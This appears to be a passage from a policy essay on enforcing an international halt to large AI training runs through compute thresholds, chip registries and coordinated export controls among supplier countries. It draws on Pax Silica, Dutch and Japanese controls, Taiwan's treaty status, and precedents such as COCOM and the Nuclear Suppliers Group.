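Public test results give weaker support. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The previous record was 169, and the new score is above the earlier trend. They caution that this is only one data point.

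### Gains after training

Scores on the same index have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. These models get part of their ability from further training after the main run and part from the computing power they use on each answer, and a limit on the main run restricts neither. Scher and colleagues' separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers further training, but 16 H100s could reach that cap in six months.

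Someone with a published model may not need to train one. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. At $3 an hour, $1,000 rents one H100 for two weeks. Only controls on how people use chips could prevent this, and they would have to cover very small users.

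Measuring chips in H100-equivalents also understates how quickly they are improving at running models. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Someone who replaced 16 H100-equivalents of old chips with the same number of H100-equivalents of new ones could run more agents without exceeding the limit.

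### Many small sites and gaming cards

Training usually requires fast links because the chips share their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full update at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips are idle most of the time. But if each site trains alone for 500 steps before sharing its changes, the exchange adds only about 3% to the training time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, however, which can make training less effective.

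Developers have shown that training across distant sites works on a small scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP (by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token), which is 6% of the strictest proposed limit. This result doesn't show that a 10^26 FLOP run would work the same way.

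Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Six of them could complete 10^26 FLOP in 96 days if they lost no time to communication, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Chip records could still show that 30,000 chips were missing.

Gaming cards are a smaller gap, but few proposals cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out, and Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. The cards use ordinary graphics memory, so inspectors who tracked high-bandwidth memory would miss them. If each card did a tenth of an H100's useful work, ten thousand cards could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in 29 days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take eight years, so the cards matter mainly under a strict limit on training compute. Real runs would probably take longer, because the cards have less memory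 and slower links.

### Waiting for chips to wear out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that non-parties' stocks will shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. AI chips generally last several years, but Epoch AI notes that the exact figures are controversial. If companies sell 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the total sold since 2022 will reach about 55 million by the end of the year. If all production then stopped and 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 19 million would be left after ten years. If 25% failed each year, 3 million would be left. If half failed each year, about 54,000 would be left, which is still more than the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

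Wear limits a country with few chips more than one with many. If 25% of its chips failed each year, a country with 50,000 H100s would have fewer than 29,000 left after two years, although it could still do a slower training run. Obsolescence helps less, because owners retire old chips when better ones replace them. If the parties stopped production, owners would have good reason to keep their old chips running.

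A registry of new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If it began in January 2027, it would cover about 60% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that year, and 85% a year later. But the 55 million older H100-equivalents would still exist, and each year of delay would add to them. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

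### Lowering the limits

The parties could respond to better algorithms by lowering the training limit. MIRI's draft would let its technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last 30 days unless the Council objected. That is fast enough to keep up with research, but enforcing the new limits would be harder than changing them.

After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the 10^24 FLOP limit would have to fall to 10^23 to forbid the same capability. To keep the five-year margin, the parties would also have to reduce the number of H100-equivalents that people may keep unmonitored from 16 to 1.6. A single Google TPUv7, equivalent to 2.3 H100s, would exceed that, so inspectors would have to monitor every owner of a modern AI chip. An agreement that starts with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could lower it tenfold twice before reaching 10^24.

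### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would slow the fall in the number of chips needed by banning research into more efficient algorithms. They would enforce the ban with interviews, auditors inside selected organisations and protection for whistleblowers, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. Chip controls would also help limit the banned research, because it takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs.

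METR's finding makes such a ban both more important and harder to check. If AI systems do much of the research, inspectors have fewer people to interview. These systems need chips, so inspectors could forbid their use for AI research in a monitored data centre. To do so, they would have to distinguish AI research from other programming. They could not enforce the ban on unmonitored chips.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that progress outside the agreement could eventually cancel the members' advantage in computing power, but they think a country with few chips would need many years to achieve this. That is plausible, since today's rate of progress depends on companies with millions of chips. If the restrictions meant that the number of chips needed halved every four years instead of every eight months, a tenfold reduction would take 13 years. They also think a halt might have to last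 for decades, so the parties would still have to lower the limits at least once.

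## Whether the supplier countries would act together and keep to it

If an agreement has to last for decades, the supplier governments must keep refusing profitable sales for that long. A country can control an essential step in chip production and still choose not to restrict access to it, because its companies would lose customers or it fears retaliation. Since 2022, American pressure has driven most of the allies' restrictions on sales to China. No group of suppliers has yet used chips to limit AI among its own members.

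### How American law reaches goods made abroad

The foreign direct product rule makes the allies' consent less necessary. It lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes outside the United States using certain American technology, software or machines. This applies even if the goods contain no American parts and never pass through an American port.

A trader who wants to send a Chinese customer high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that SK Hynix made in South Korea needs an American licence, even if South Korean law allows the sale. The United States requires the licence because HBM has been a controlled product since December 2024, SK Hynix's plants use American machines, and the American rule covers sales to China.

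Under a related provision, a foreign product normally falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is being sent to one of a few countries under embargo. For some lithography machines, a single such part is enough.

The US government enforces these provisions against companies. A chipmaker that ignores them can face large fines and lose access to American machines and software, which no advanced fab can currently do without. The threat works less well when a customer lies to the chipmaker. Huawei obtained AI processors made by TSMC through Sophgo, even though the foreign direct product rule already barred TSMC from making them for Huawei.

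At the start of an agreement, the rule would let the United States forbid most exports of advanced chips to non-parties within weeks, while parliaments in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul were still debating their own laws. But over time it gives foreign companies a reason to buy machines without American parts. Their governments may also come to resent another country deciding what they can export.

In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and the United States lifted the embargo in November. European governments would find it much harder to defy the United States over chips, since their companies need American machines and software every day. But the pipeline dispute shows that allies who share an adversary may still refuse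 to let the United States set their export policy.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell there, so American manufacturers lost sales that foreign competitors might pick up. The US government therefore pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

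| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | United States and Netherlands | Agree privately to limit exports of immersion lithography machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims authority over some less precise ASML machines with any American content, if they are for advanced fabs |
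| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences for some machines that ASML had still been shipping |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the less precise machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule for further chipmaking equipment |

Japan's rules required individual licences for exports to all but 42 friendly countries and territories. They didn't name China, which made the policy look neutral. The rules also let officials approve sales to China, so the length of Japan's list of controlled items is weak evidence of how strictly Japan applies it.

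The Dutch controls took a year to have their full effect. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping immersion machines to China until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. According to Dylan, the scale of the shipments surprised the Dutch government. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in the same way a year later. Governments would therefore need to freeze exports on the day they announced an agreement and work out the licensing rules afterwards.

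The Dutch rules of September 2024 covered much the same machines as the American rules of October 2023. They added little to the restrictions on China, but once they were in force the American rule no longer applied, so ASML again dealt with its own government. A treaty could usefully adopt this method by letting each supplier country choose between passing an equivalent law and having the American rule apply to its companies. Most would probably prefer their own law.

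### Whether ASML gives the Netherlands leverage

Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about these negotiations to test whether a chokepoint gives a smaller country influence over a larger one. ASML should be the most favourable case for such influence, because no other company makes EUV machines. The interviews support the view that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did. One former US official said, "The Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to."

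Dylan questions whether the Dutch won anything in return for their controls. American officials described their own controls of October 2022 as a "down payment" to show that American companies would also lose sales, but Dylan argues that the United States would not have adopted them unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch also got several months before their controls began, but according to Dylan the two governments had agreed that timetable in advance.

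The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning. One official called it a "pistol on the table". The United States waited mainly because the Biden administration was committed to working with allies, and some officials also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

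Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. Besides the light source from San Diego, ASML needs inspection technology developed in San Jose, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its machines also contain American-designed chips. The Netherlands would hurt American chipmakers by stopping deliveries, but it could destroy ASML's business. Dylan concludes that a smaller country has real leverage only if the larger one can't easily replace the supplies, would lose more from a cut-off, and can't force the smaller one to give in by retaliating.

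The interviews concern one dispute about older machines, and the people interviewed have an interest in how others judge their negotiating. The Dutch never threatened to cut off ASML's American customers, so the interviews show only that fear of such a threat didn't influence American decisions, not that the threat would have failed.

Still, they suggest that the United States could bring a reluctant supplier into an agreement more easily than a supplier could keep the United States in one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be stronger together, because the United States could not replace all their products for many years. But Belfield doubts the East Asian suppliers because they depend on the United States for defence, and the same doubt applies to the Netherlands, which depends on it through NATO.

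### Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would press allies to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Foreign companies that didn't comply could lose American components, software or customers. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised concerns about the bill on the same visit to Washington when he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica. He objected that it would make it hard for ASML even to service machines it had already delivered. According to TaiwanPlus' *Netherlands Pushes Back on US China Chip Curbs*, he also warned that it could give the United States control over Dutch national security decisions.

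The dispute over servicing matters a great deal for an agreement because existing fabs depend on servicing from week to week. If members wanted to slow production in a country that stayed out, they would probably first ask the Netherlands to stop servicing the fabs there.

A treaty that the Dutch had helped to write would address most of Sjoerdsma's objection about sovereignty. His other objection, the commercial loss, would remain, but the other parties could afford to cover it. ASML earned about €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in 2024. If a fifth of that came from China, replacing it would cost €1.3 billion a year, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres.

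### The growth of Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States and six other countries signed the declaration that began Pax Silica. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) names the six as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Some accounts list more countries because other governments attended without signing. The Netherlands was one of them, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan, Canada and the EU as guests.

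Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and several European countries joined over the following months. The Netherlands and Germany followed in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on the 25th. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, expected 24 member countries by the end of that week. It also cites a French description of the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

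Countries joined Pax Silica mainly to secure supplies and investment. During the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government could sign the declaration and still support a ban on the most dangerous training runs, but the declaration is in tension with the kind of agreement that would need the cooperation of Pax Silica's members.

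### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration in an attempt to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the definitions cover materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity as well as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's existing protections and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on technology security.

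European governments had objected before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions, a dispute over the American term "superintelligence" and possible limits on the EU's freedom to make its own rules. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission nevertheless expected to sign within the week.

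There is no sign that they did. Science and Technology Daily still counted the United States and nine partners on 25 November. So did Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) on 3 December, although that article is datelined 17 November and may not reflect later signatures.

| Supplier or transit country | Original Pax Silica declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
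|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan, South Korea | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed early 2026 | Signed |
| Netherlands, Germany | Signed June 2026 | No reported signature by early December |
| Taiwan | Guest, has not signed | Has not signed |
| China | Outside | Outside |

An agreement to stop production would need the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. To last, it would also need the Netherlands. Taiwan and China have not signed the San Francisco Declaration, and there is no report that the Netherlands has. Malaysia, where inspectors would need to trace memory exports, has not signed either.

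Neither declaration is legally binding. The San Francisco Declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that specific measures depend on later decisions by each government. A signatory could approve a sale over the others' objections without breaking any obligation.

The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had appropriated or how much had been spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for the cargo-verification platform that begins in Panama, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won the contract.

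Pax Silica could still save time in building a chip agreement. Officials in the supply-chain working group could draw up a common control list, and the Panama platform could provide some of the shipping records for a registry. The members would then have to accept duties they have so far avoided, starting with a promise not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

### How a treaty could bind Taiwan

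Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan diplomatically, and it lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, so it can't sign a treaty that is open only to states the UN recognises. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs treaties between states, agreements with other subjects of international law can still be binding. Governments have used several methods to include Taiwan.

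One way to include Taiwan is to define membership so that it doesn't depend on statehood. The World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, a few weeks after China. The convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific goes further by letting a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound. The entity can then take part in decisions and settle disputes by binding arbitration. Taiwan takes part under the name Chinese Taipei, and China is also a member. A chip treaty could admit "chip-producing entities" in the same way.

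Another method, which Scher and colleagues want to use, is to copy the 1971 three-way agreement on nuclear inspections in Taiwan. The inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working towards a weapon. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor and end the programme, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist gave evidence of it to American intelligence. The arrangement worked because Taiwan depended on the United States, and that dependence would help with chips as well.

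Taiwan could also pass the treaty's rules as its own law, which would bind TSMC directly. Taiwan already controls exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers for which exporters need a licence. Domestic law would give inspectors a right to enter the fabs without requiring any foreign government to take a position on Taiwan's legal status.

Taiwan would want something in return, though it is in a weaker position to get it. As a member like those in the tuna convention, it could challenge another party's violations, but if it only passed a law and signed an agreement with Washington, it would depend on the United States to do so on its behalf. It might be asked to limit its most important industry while China, which claims the island, sat on the governing council. The founders could make this easier to accept by giving Taiwan the same information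 about Chinese fabs that China received about TSMC's.

China would probably resist full membership for Taiwan, but its participation in the WTO and the tuna convention shows that it can accept Taiwan under a suitable name. A deal that required China's consent would have to settle how Taiwan would take part before it could cover Taiwan's chip packaging plants, the most important in the world.

### How steady American policy has been

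The United States can compel other supplier countries more easily than they can compel it, so an agreement would depend heavily on whether the United States kept its promises. Its policy on AI chips has changed often.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, capping exports of computing power to most countries |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier controls |
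| May 2025 | Announces that it will withdraw the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Decides to let H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | Ends the presumption of denial for some chips, including the H200 |
| June 2026 | Abruptly restricts foreign access to the most advanced American AI models |
| November 2026 | Restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad |

The Diffusion Rule divided even the EU, placing ten members in the favoured group and the other 17 under caps, although companies can move goods freely within the single market. Two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Governments that had just started to plan around their quotas had to begin again.

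The January 2026 change relaxed the most important restriction, the one on selling advanced chips to China. Officials used to presume that they would deny export applications, but they now consider each one on its merits if the chip is below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter must have the chips tested in the United States, and the total computing power it sends to China from a given product can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

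These conditions protect American supply better than they would protect an agreement. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, subject to licences. Those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three days. China has taken few H200s because of a decision by its own government.

The change also made American requests to allies harder to justify. The Netherlands and Japan had given up sales of chipmaking machines so that China could not make advanced chips, and the United States then offered to sell China such chips. Trump had announced the H200 sales with a 25% payment to the US government, which must have strengthened the suspicion that the controls were negotiable. Selling chips while withholding machines arguably keeps China dependent, as Khan recommended in 2021, but the allies bear most of the cost of that policy because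 ASML and Tokyo Electron lose Chinese customers while Nvidia gains them.

Allied officials have complained about being surprised. Euronews (2026) reports that European governments were unprepared when they lost access to American models in June, just as Brussels was about to join Pax Silica. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Emirati official Omran Sharaf asks that partners adopt similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) calls the administration's use of export controls on chips "somewhat erratic".

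American policy on chipmaking machines has been much steadier. The Dutch have withheld EUV machines from China since 2019 under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration, and the controls on other advanced equipment have mostly become stricter. An agreement that began with machines would therefore rest on the restrictions the United States has been most willing to keep. But it would also have the least effect in its first years, because it would not restrict existing fabs and chips.

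The executive branch made nearly all the reversals on chips, and a new president, or the same one, could undo those decisions within weeks. Congress could make some controls more durable by writing them into law, as it is trying to do with the ban on Blackwell-class sales. A treaty approved by the Senate would be only slightly harder to abandon. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each time after six months' notice. Other supplier countries should probably assume that any American commitment could end with a change of government, and ask for terms that would take time to undo, such as inspectors already working in American data centres.

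### What earlier export-control groups imply

Governments have coordinated controls on exports of sensitive technology since the start of the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc and China. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) restricts nuclear exports. All three have relied on their members' national laws.

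| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1949–1994 | Since 1996 | Since 1975 |
| Members | 17 at the end | 42 | 48 |
| Russia and China | Targets of the controls | Russia is a member, China is not | Both are members |
| Decisions on rules | Unanimous | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Veto over another member's exports | Yes, for listed goods | No | No |
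| Example of leakage | Toshiba's milling machines | Western chips in Russian weapons | Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network |

COCOM had the strongest rule, which required a member to get the others' agreement before selling a listed product to the Soviet bloc. One lenient government therefore could not undercut the rest without breaking the rule. A chip agreement would benefit from the same rule, since a buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs only one willing seller. But COCOM's members accepted the rule because they feared the same adversary, and they disbanded the group soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. If China joined an AI agreement, the parties would have no such common adversary, so they would have to be as worried about dangerous AI as COCOM's members were about the Soviet Union.

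COCOM members could veto exports, but some prohibited sales still went through. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The exporters described the machines falsely in their licence applications. The other members learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company reported it in late 1985, when the machines were already in use. Someone with 12,000 H100s could finish several forbidden training runs in the time it took to discover that sale. A chip agreement would therefore need physical inspections as well as paperwork, and protection for people who report violations.

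The Wassenaar Arrangement requires unanimity to change its export control lists, so Russia could still block changes after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024, the United States and several allies began to adopt matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. A unanimity rule would be dangerous for AI chip controls because chip technology changes quickly and a single member could prevent the rules from being updated. Scher and colleagues avoid this in their draft by letting the technical body change limits without waiting for the Council.

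Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but a member can still approve a sale that another has turned down. Russia has kept obtaining Western chips for its weapons through traders in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, often because the chips were too ordinary to be on the original export control lists. If an AI agreement set a low limit on training, its parties would have the same trouble controlling gaming cards.

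The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement that includes China. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and since 1992 its members have generally supplied reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspections of all their nuclear sites. Chip suppliers could likewise supply only countries that accept inspections of all their data centres. The group can set its condition because the International Atomic Energy Agency already has inspectors and most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers of AI chips would have to create an equivalent inspectorate and treaty.

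Large members have also bent the NSG's rules for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States obtained an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. China then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them. Under a chip agreement, the United States might ask for similar treatment for Israel or the United Arab Emirates, and China might ask for it for Pakistan. The parties should therefore decide in advance what conditions an exempted country must accept, such as inspectors in every large data centre.

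Smugglers evaded nuclear export controls by working through countries outside the NSG. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who helped to build his country's bomb, sold centrifuge technology to Libya. His network had parts made at a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, until American and European authorities intercepted a cargo in 2003. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates now matter to the AI chip trade, as do Taiwan and Singapore, and none of the four belongs to the NSG or Wassenaar.

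None of these groups limited what its leading members built for themselves. COCOM's members kept developing weapons, and the NSG includes all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. The fact that governments have jointly refused sales to others therefore doesn't show that they would accept limits on their own AI projects. The closer precedents are the arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union each destroyed its own missiles under inspection by the other. The United States withdrew from one of those treaties in 2019.
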